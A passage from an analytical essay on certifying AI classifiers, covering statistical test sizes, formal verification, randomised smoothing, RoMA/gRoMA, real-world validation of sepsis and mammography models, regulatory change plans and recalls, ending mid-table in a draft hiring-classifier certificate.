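These numbers are for a single attempt. A program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 cases without a failure. If its maker can retake the test with fresh cases and report only the best result, 14 attempts give it an even chance of passing. A certification scheme therefore has to count failed attempts too.

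### Measuring a rate, and splitting it by group

Most classifiers fail now and then, so a certifier usually wants to know how often. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a measured rate differs from the true one by *t* or more:

P(|measured − true| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and *t* to 0.01 gives *n* = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. That many cases are enough to estimate any rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

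The hiring classifier's test used 1,000 applications, but only the 200 suitable applicants count towards its sensitivity of 75%. With 200 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 9.6 points either way. To reduce the margin to one point, the assessor would need 18,400 suitable applicants, or about 92,000 applications if one in five is suitable. Recruiters would spend 4,600 hours judging those applications at three minutes each.

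Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative sample size because it holds whatever the true rate is. For a rate near 75%, the normal approximation requires about 7,200 suitable applicants, still far more than 200.

Splitting the sample makes each margin wider. Suppose the assessor does collect 18,400 suitable applicants and then reports the result for each group:

| Group's share of the sample | Cases | Margin, in percentage points |
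|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18,400 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 9,200 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1,840 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 370 | 7.1 |

If men and women each make up half the sample and have the same measured sensitivity, the true gap could still be 2.8 points, so the test would barely justify certifying a gap of at most three points. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, the true gap between it and everyone else could be more than four points even if the measured gap were zero, so the test would not justify the same certification.

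Checking many groups also produces more false findings. With ten separate groups and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in all ten margins at once needs about 30,000 cases per group.

### Where the test cases come from

These calculations assume that the assessor draws test cases independently and from the same distribution as the cases that will arise in use. If that is false, a larger sample mostly increases confidence in a wrong estimate.

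Suppose a car's pedestrian detector never misses anyone by day but misses one person in ten at night, and 5% of the car's driving is at night. The detector's overall failure rate is 0.5%. An assessor who tests it on 30,000 daytime pictures will find no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate, which is a fiftieth of the true rate.

Test cases can just as easily fail to be independent. The 208,884 images used to verify SMIRK, the simulated braking system, are a very large sample of distances and angles, but they show only three human figures, so they are a tiny sample of pedestrians. Braking in all 25 driving scenarios would put SMIRK's failure rate below about 11% if the scenarios had been drawn at random from real traffic. The team instead chose them to cover combinations of conditions, which is a sensible way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often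 they occur.

A simulator can supply billions of cases, but they may not be realistic. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) compared five computer models of how students learn, all of which predicted real students' answers adequately. But in the test domain where agreement was lowest, two models gave the same answer about which of eight tutoring methods was best only about 27% of the time. Some of the settings were designed to produce conflict, so disagreement may be rarer elsewhere. Still, a simulator's fit to past data is weak evidence that it can rank products or predict their failures. Kadir's procedure names a best method only if it passes several checks, and otherwise reports that the evidence is insufficient. Certification schemes for AI could also include a verdict of insufficient evidence.

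### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range instead of a sample. A program either proves that the network behaves in a stated way on all of them or finds an input on which it doesn't.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes to decide whether the aircraft should turn. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

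Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Such a result couldn't rule out a bad instruction somewhere between the tested points.

Guy Katz and colleagues attempted such proofs in *Reluplex* (2017). Each of the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one, so the method splits the problem into cases only where it has to and discards combinations that can't occur.

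The method proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, which means the property had been too strict.

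Verification has become much faster since then. In 2017, one property took more than four days of computing, and the method still ran out of time on four networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers had AI write the code.

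Formal verification is now more tractable for narrow questions than Levy and Perl suggest. They consider it intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 narrow questions about six image classifiers. The winning tool settled 95% of them, each within 1,000 seconds.

But those questions were much more modest than the ones about ACAS Xu. Image classifiers have no written specification to prove, so researchers usually prove *local robustness*, which means that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters its label. For one classifier, the allowed change was 2 out of 255 brightness steps per colour value. The classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove robustness for only 66.0% of them. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labelled only 57.2% of unchanged images correctly, and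 the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%. A certifier who demanded more robustness could therefore get a less accurate product. Another set of problems was also modest, covering camera movements of at most a hundredth of a millimetre.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants in the main track gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and gave 3,164 correct answers. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof can fail for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

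### Randomised smoothing

Assessors can use randomised smoothing to get a guarantee for larger networks without analysing their internal workings. The assessor adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and takes the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same label, small changes to the original image can't easily change the result.

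Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how large a change is safe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability at least *p*A and every other label has probability at most *p*B, then the label can't change within a radius of

*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.25, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

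The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows one value to change by up to 0.32 if the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly over a small colour image with 3,072 values, each can shift by about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness steps out of 255.

Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so the assessor has to estimate *p*A from a sample, as *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out. The rule of three applies here too. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, *p*A is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, which limits the radius to 0.86. This is one of the few places where the sampling assumption certainly holds, because the assessor generates the noise. The guarantee is still probabilistic, unlike a formal proof.

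The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. A maker who certified that version and sold the faster original would be selling an uncertified product. The standard method protects only against changes that fit within a ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about the method.

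Some networks are certifiable by design because their structure limits how quickly their output can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, warns that such a model can be "certifiable but not robust". Every input can have a valid radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, but the radii may be too small to matter.

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, demonstrated a related problem with programs that infer intended movements from brain signals. The certificate guaranteed that if the input changed by at most ε, the output would move by at most *L* × ε, where *L* is a number calculated from the network. The guarantee held for all nine people tested, yet deliberately chosen changes within the limit reduced one program's accuracy by 25.7%. The bound was so loose that the program's answer could change while the output stayed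 within it. Randomised smoothing does guarantee the label, but a buyer who saw only "robustness certified" couldn't tell which of the two guarantees a program had.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The second step of Levy and Perl's certification procedure uses two statistical tools to test a system against the limit set by a public authority. Both treat the classifier as a black box, so an outside assessor can use them without access to the maker's code.

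The first tool examines one input at a time. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe its steps:

1. Make a large number of copies of an image, often 1,000, each with small random changes.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If not, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If they still don't, report that the method has failed.
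4. Use the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong label's confidence would exceed a limit, such as 60%.

In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the image's robustness score was about 96%.

RoMA needs relatively few copies because it fits a normal curve to their scores. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies without a failure would support a failure rate no lower than 0.3%. RoMA can report much smaller rates because it extends the curve beyond the observed scores. That is reasonable for a rate of a few per cent. But a rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the mean, while the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually little more than three above it. No test on those scores can confirm that the curve still fits twice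 as far out. The distribution can't be exactly normal anyway, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

The assumption often fails even within the observed range. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz tested had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, the method produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and about 90% in another. Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the range of inputs until the scores become normal or counting every possible case. Counting every case is rarely feasible. Narrowing the range would exclude conditions from the certificate just to make the statistics work, and drivers would still meet those conditions.

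The second tool, gRoMA, extends the result from single images to a whole category, such as aeroplanes. It draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on those the classifier labels correctly, averages the scores and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested it on ten categories with 100 images each. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and the reported chance of a score being off by more than five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category.

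That last figure also depends on the assumption that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their average. If we know only that each score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound for 100 images and a margin of five points is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information. Without the assumption about standard deviations, 95% confidence would require about 740 images per category, and a margin of five points would still be far too wide for most safety claims.

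### Agreement within one per cent

Levy and Perl cite a comparison from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which checked RoMA against an algorithm that divides up the whole input range and calculates exactly how much of it produces failures. The exact algorithm finished on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's results were within one percentage point of the exact figures on all six.

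The true failure rates of those networks ranged from about 11% to 95%. For the safest one, the exact rate was 10.60%, and RoMA's estimate of 9.64% made it look slightly safer than it was. An error of about one percentage point is tolerable at that failure rate, but it is ten million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. The exact algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks in the comparison, so nobody could check RoMA's scores of 97% to 99% for them.

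The same researchers also tested language classifiers on sentences with typing errors. The scores weren't normally distributed, as the method assumes they are, but RoMA's estimate for one model, 94.44%, was close to the exact figure of 94.61%. The method can evidently work even when that assumption fails. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a good estimate of this kind carries no formal guarantee.

### The emergency-braking case

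Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit and divide it among three hazards: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise. They multiply each hazard's failure probability by how often the hazard occurs, and the total must stay within the limit.

This budget is the most practical part of the proposal. Suppose each hazard receives a third of it. If scratches affect one hour in a thousand, the detector is allowed to fail in at most 3.3 of every ten million such hours. Noise is always present, so its limit is a thousand times stricter. Engineers can see where they need to improve the detector, and the public can see which risks the authority accepted.

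The developer then runs gRoMA on correctly labelled images of pedestrians, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most one in a billion. Levy and Perl conclude that the procedure produces "a concrete, auditable certificate" for this system. But the assessment they describe is hypothetical, and they report no number of images, measured failure rate or verdict.

The sample size alone would be a serious obstacle. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples this limit requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For a margin of one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Hoeffding's inequality is the wrong tool for very rare failures, because counting failures directly would require only 4.6 billion trials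 without a failure.

The units don't match either. The limit is per hour, while the tools measure failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. A failure on one image may not matter if the system gets the next one right, so an assessor would need a model of how failures on individual images lead to a missed pedestrian.

### Robustness and the failure rate on the road

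gRoMA's robustness score leaves out images that the classifier got wrong to begin with. The classifier in the gRoMA experiment labeled 93.7% of ordinary images correctly. If a classifier with that accuracy kept the correct label on 99.5% of slightly altered copies, its robustness score would imply a failure rate of 0.5%. But counting the images it got wrong to begin with, it would be right about 93.2% of the time, a failure rate of 6.8%.

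A program can be perfectly robust and still useless. A hiring classifier that rejects every applicant will give the same answer however much noise an assessor adds. A detector that consistently mistakes people in work clothes for traffic cones could receive a large certified radius for each mistake.

Robustness tests also cover changes unlike most of what goes wrong on a road. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van changes the picture by far more than any certified radius. RoMA models accidental damage, such as a scratched lens, but its standard experiments change each pixel at random, whereas a scratch affects a whole line of pixels. Formal verification and smoothing, on the other hand, cover the worst possible change, even if it would hardly ever occur by accident, so failing such a test doesn't mean that a product fails often.

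The methods therefore support different claims:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean test cases | The program fails in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, with 95% confidence | Independent cases, drawn as they arise in use |
| Formal verification | The network never gives a stated output anywhere in a stated range | A well-chosen property and a correct tool |
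| Randomised smoothing | No change within the radius alters this input's label | Use of the smoothed version, and enough noisy copies |
| RoMA | A small random change to this input rarely produces a confident mistake | Normally distributed scores, including the extremes |
| gRoMA | The same, on average, for a category of correctly labelled inputs | Representative inputs, as well as RoMA's assumptions |

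Only the first kind of evidence measures a failure rate in use. An assessor can collect enough of it before a hiring or mammography classifier goes on sale, because a useful claim might concern a failure rate of a few per cent. No one can collect enough for a braking system that is allowed one failure in a billion hours. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take about eight years to accumulate three billion hours, and the result would apply to a single product only if the maker never updated the software.

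## Whether a certificate stays true in use

After the maker of an AI product updates its software, the certificate can describe a version that nobody uses any more. A certificate can also become false while the software stays the same. The people the software is used to assess may change, a customer may use it for a new purpose, or the staff who work with it may trust it too much or stop paying attention to it.

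The hiring classifier forwards 75% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. In the invented test, a fifth of the applicants were suitable, so 65% of the CVs it forwarded came from suitable applicants. Suppose a large local employer then closes and its staff apply for every vacancy, so that only one applicant in twenty is suitable. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, only 28% of the CVs it forwards will come from suitable applicants. In practice the error rates would probably change as well, because the new applicants' CVs differ from those in the training data.

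The best evidence on such changes comes from medicine, because hospitals, unlike employers, usually find out whether the program was right.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a program in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of developing it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scoring would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect program would have an AUROC of 1.

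The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the university's researchers tested the program in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63. The program raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis.

Epic's arithmetic was correct, but the company had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. An assessor who checked only the arithmetic would have confirmed Epic's figures, and hospitals would still have bought a program that told doctors little they didn't already know.

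Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

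Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all adjusted it this way. It did better than the first version in every system. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers found similar or better results.

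| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A certificate that gave Emory's threshold of 37 would be wrong in Michigan, where an alert at that score would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. With those patients included, the program gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases rather than 60%.

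The way the researchers identified sepsis may also have made the program look better than it was. They counted a patient as a case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Alerts and the people who receive them

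For each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, staff in the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. After many false alerts, a nurse may respond more slowly to the next one. If tired staff dismiss half of the correct alerts along with the false ones, a program that catches 60% of cases helps with only 30%, although its certified sensitivity hasn't changed. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for several hours, but Wong and colleagues found that this reduced the number of alerts without making them much more accurate.

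Staff can also trust a program too much, which researchers call automation bias. A radiologist who sees a low risk score may look less carefully at the image and miss a cancer she would otherwise have found. Running the program on a test set can't reveal either problem, because no nurses or radiologists are involved. Measuring a program's effect on patients requires comparing patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't.

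### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI program sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the image.

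The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers behind the percentages.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
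| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that they had 44% less reading to do. The trial mainly aimed to check that using AI did not make interval cancers more than 20% more common. They were 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim, but the decrease could be due to chance. The press release that ecancer published says that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12%, which the data don't establish.

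The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle this, since doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mainly found them earlier.

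Testing the program only on old images could have misled a buyer about its benefit. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran version 1.7, the one used in the Swedish trial, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. It gave its highest risk score to 45% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer. The trial's best estimate was a 12% fall in these cancers, much less than the fall of nearly half that a buyer might have expected from the Norwegian result.

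The two figures are compatible. The program gave its highest score to one examination in ten, and only about 6% of those women were diagnosed with cancer in the following two years. Radiologists still had to decide whom to recall, and the trial measured the result of those decisions. The trial assigned women to each kind of screening at random, so differences in age or health are unlikely to explain the result.

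### Another clinic and a newer version

The Swedish result may not apply to other clinics. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and with radiologists who had moderate to high experience. A clinic with junior staff might get a larger benefit, or its staff might defer to the program more often. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each image would save less work.

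The product has changed too. The maker released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's full results appeared. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the same Norwegian images:

| Examinations with the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
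| Women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version was better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 instead of 0.908, but the improvement was on cancers that radiologists had already found without help. Among the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, 23 rose to the highest score and 24 dropped below it, so the total with that score barely changed. The new version also gave its highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled but who did not have cancer. Whether it would cause more false alarms in a clinic depends on how radiologists respond to its scores.

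Repeating the trial for each version would not work, because the maker would probably replace the version before the results came in. A certifier therefore needs a way to decide how much of the evidence for an old version still applies to a new one.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers get approval for future changes along with the product. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The December 2024 edition explains the three parts of a plan. First, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will retrain and test the program, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

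If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release a new version that meets these conditions without another application. A maker that departs from the plan generally breaks the law by selling the product, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. The guidance also recommends that makers disclose the plan on the label and tell users what has changed and how well the current version performs.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. The developers also had to check that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

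This is much better than trusting the maker to judge each update, because the maker commits to targets before it knows the results. But the plan's value depends on those targets. Version 2.1 of the mammography program would pass if the plan required a higher AUROC, but would fail if the plan allowed no increase in high scores among needlessly recalled women. Such tests also normally use stored data, so they can miss a change in how radiologists respond.

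The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes is vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the maker's documentation must be. If an assessor accepted "retraining to improve accuracy" as a planned change, almost any update would qualify.

European medical-device law is stricter, and an update may require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say that the cost often leads makers to leave a program unchanged after release. (Cobbaert works for Philips, which makes such devices.) This can also harm patients, because an unchanged program may become less accurate as hospitals and patients change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the device law. Freyer and colleagues expect legislators to adopt the proposal in 2027 or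 2028, if at all. They support the idea but note that a maker can only plan for changes it foresees.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Change plans cover the maker's changes to the product. Detecting changes in patients or staff requires monitoring the product in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list the AI Act's provisions on this, which will matter once the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. Article 72 requires makers to monitor such systems after sale, Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, and Article 26 sets duties for organisations that use the systems.

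Incident reports work best for failures that people notice at once, such as a crash or a mix-up between two patients. A gradual loss of accuracy, such as a fall in the hiring classifier's sensitivity from 75% to 60%, may produce no incident. A missed breast cancer is found later, but some cancers appear between screenings even when two radiologists read every image, so a single case is weak evidence against the program.

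A clinic can count cases instead, but it may be too small to learn much. At the Swedish trial's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 interval cancers, and chance alone would typically move that number by about four. If an update made these cancers 50% more common, the clinic would see about 23 and couldn't be sure anything was wrong. Norway's national programme, which screens about 250,000 women a year, would see a rise from about 390 to 580. That is far too large to be chance, though the full count wouldn't be available for two years. To monitor rare harms, clinics therefore need to share their results and record which version of the program they used.

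### Recalls and expiry dates

The maker of a faulty medical device may recall it to correct the problem or remove it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that took the same route to market.

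*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. The median time to recall was about 15 months. Among recalled devices, the most common type of reported problem was that people had not used the product as its maker expected. Such use can take a narrow system outside its operating domain.

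Both studies suggest that testing before release helps. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was much less certain once they allowed for other features of the devices. Makers had recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware and 2% of software-only products, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI.

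A low number of recalls doesn't mean that few devices failed, either. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of incident reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Makers had recalled 22 of those 826, half of all the recalled devices. The search may have missed reports that named a product differently. Still, a certifier who waited for public reports before re-examining a product would have had no warning about many of the recalled devices.

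An expiry date requires a review even when nobody has complained, but the AI Act allows four or five years, which is long compared with 15 months. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. This puts the burden of proof on the maker, whereas an assessor needs evidence that a product has failed before withdrawing an ordinary certificate.

Elapsed time is a crude trigger for reassessment, so a certification scheme would need others too. For software that reads mammograms, a certifier could require a new assessment when the maker releases an update not covered by its update plan, when a clinic buys a different type of scanner or has fewer radiologists read each image, or when the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) exceeds an agreed limit. The clinic would have to report its own changes, since the maker may not know about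 them.

### Whether outcome trials cost too much

Most makers, such as a small company that sells hiring software, could not afford anything like the Swedish trial. It involved more than 100,000 women and took almost five years from the first screening to the full results, but it couldn't establish whether interval cancers had fallen. If the true fall is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If certification required a trial like the Swedish one, only the largest companies could obtain it, and useful products might never reach the market. Freyer and colleagues add that conventional trials can be poorly suited to measuring how an algorithm performs.

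The amount of testing required can depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A spam filter needs a test set and a way to recover lost mail. A hospital can first test a program that advises doctors by having it score patients without showing anyone the scores. This costs little and shows whether the program is accurate on the hospital's own patients, though not how staff will respond to it. The hospital could then introduce it in some wards before others and compare the results.

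Non-randomised studies are cheaper than randomised trials but give less certain answers. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper cites two non-randomised studies of AI in mammography, in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18%. The Swedish trial also found a rise, of 29%. But one of the non-randomised studies found 32% fewer false positives, and the Swedish trial found no such fall. The programs and clinics differed, so both results may be correct. A regulator who had only the non-randomised study couldn't tell whether AI had reduced the false positives or something else had changed at the same time.

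Somebody other than the seller would have to decide how high the stakes are, because sellers save money by calling them low. The number of people affected should count as well as the harm to each, especially as a widely used product can spread the cost of a trial over many customers. Epic's second sepsis model is a strong candidate for a trial on both grounds, but the study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to test whether the model saves lives, and they call for research on that question. The 95 healthcare organisations that had adopted the model by August 2025 could have helped to answer it by introducing the model in random order. Researchers could then have compared deaths in hospitals already using it with deaths in those still waiting for it.

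## What a certificate would have to measure

The maker of a hiring classifier can't run a trial as large as the Swedish one, but it can pay for a certificate that states what an assessor tested and which results would have led to a refusal. Most published measures of AI ethics give an assessor little help in deciding when to refuse. Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the 791 measures they reviewed came with a criterion for judging the result. No paper they read had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. Their search ended in early 2024, so newer work may do better.

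One way to choose measures comes from system safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system, and a criterion is the limit it has to stay within. An attribute outside its limit creates a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. A certifier can start from the harm and work backwards to the attribute. In hiring, the main harm is that a suitable person loses the chance of a job. One hazard is that the program rejects too many suitable applicants, so the attribute to measure is the share of suitable applicants it forwards, and the criterion might be at least 70%.

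Another hazard is that recruiters rely too heavily on the program. Researchers can measure how often people accept its recommendations and how far it shifts their own judgement. But of the measures that Rismani and colleagues linked to lost resources or opportunities, only 7.1% examined how people interact with a system's output. Surveys of applicants would be cheap, though Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which harms such self-reported measures indicate.

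### A draft certificate for the hiring classifier

The table shows a draft certificate with invented figures.

| Field | Entry in the certificate | What a box-checking scheme would accept | Grounds for refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.2, at a threshold of 0.5, forwards at least 70% of suitable applicants | "Fair and responsible AI" | The 95% interval extends below 70% |
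| Operating domain | Applications in German for office jobs at large firms, only to decide which CVs recruiters read | "For use in recruitment" | Customers' records reveal other uses |
| Job performance | 75% of hires above the threshold did well after a year, and 50% of those below it | Agreement with recruiters' past decisions | The interval for the difference includes zero |
| Errors by group | Share of suitable applicants forwarded, by sex and age, with intervals | One average for everybody | The true gap could exceed 10 points |
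| Limits | Set by a public panel and published before the test | Targets the seller chose after the test | Somebody changed a limit or hid a failed attempt |
| Effect on hiring | Comparison of vacancies with and without the program | "A human makes the final decision" | New staff perform worse, or one group's chances fall |
| Appeals | Number of appeals, waiting time and decisions changed | A link to a complaints form | Reviewers uphold most rejections of suitable test applicants |
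| Monitoring | Recruiters read 1,000 rejected CVs every quarter | A written monitoring plan | More than 85 of the 1,000 are suitable, or no report arrives |
| Expiry | After one year, or when the version, threshold or use changes | Five years, with withdrawal "in serious cases" | The seller releases a version outside an agreed update plan |

**Job performance** is the hardest evidence to collect, because an employer sees it only in the people it hires. In the example, twelve employers each interviewed 50 randomly chosen applicants whom the program would have rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants these were. The employers hired 60 of these 600 people, along with 340 whom the program had forwarded. A year later, managers who didn't know the scores judged that 30 of the 60 (50%) and 255 of the 340 (75%) were doing well, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% interval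 11.5 to 38.5). Managers can be prejudiced too, so the certificate should state who rated the staff and on what scale.

**Errors by group.** The assessor collected 6,000 new applications, and two recruiters judged each one without seeing its score. They considered 1,200 applicants suitable.

| Suitable applicants | Tested | Forwarded | Share forwarded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
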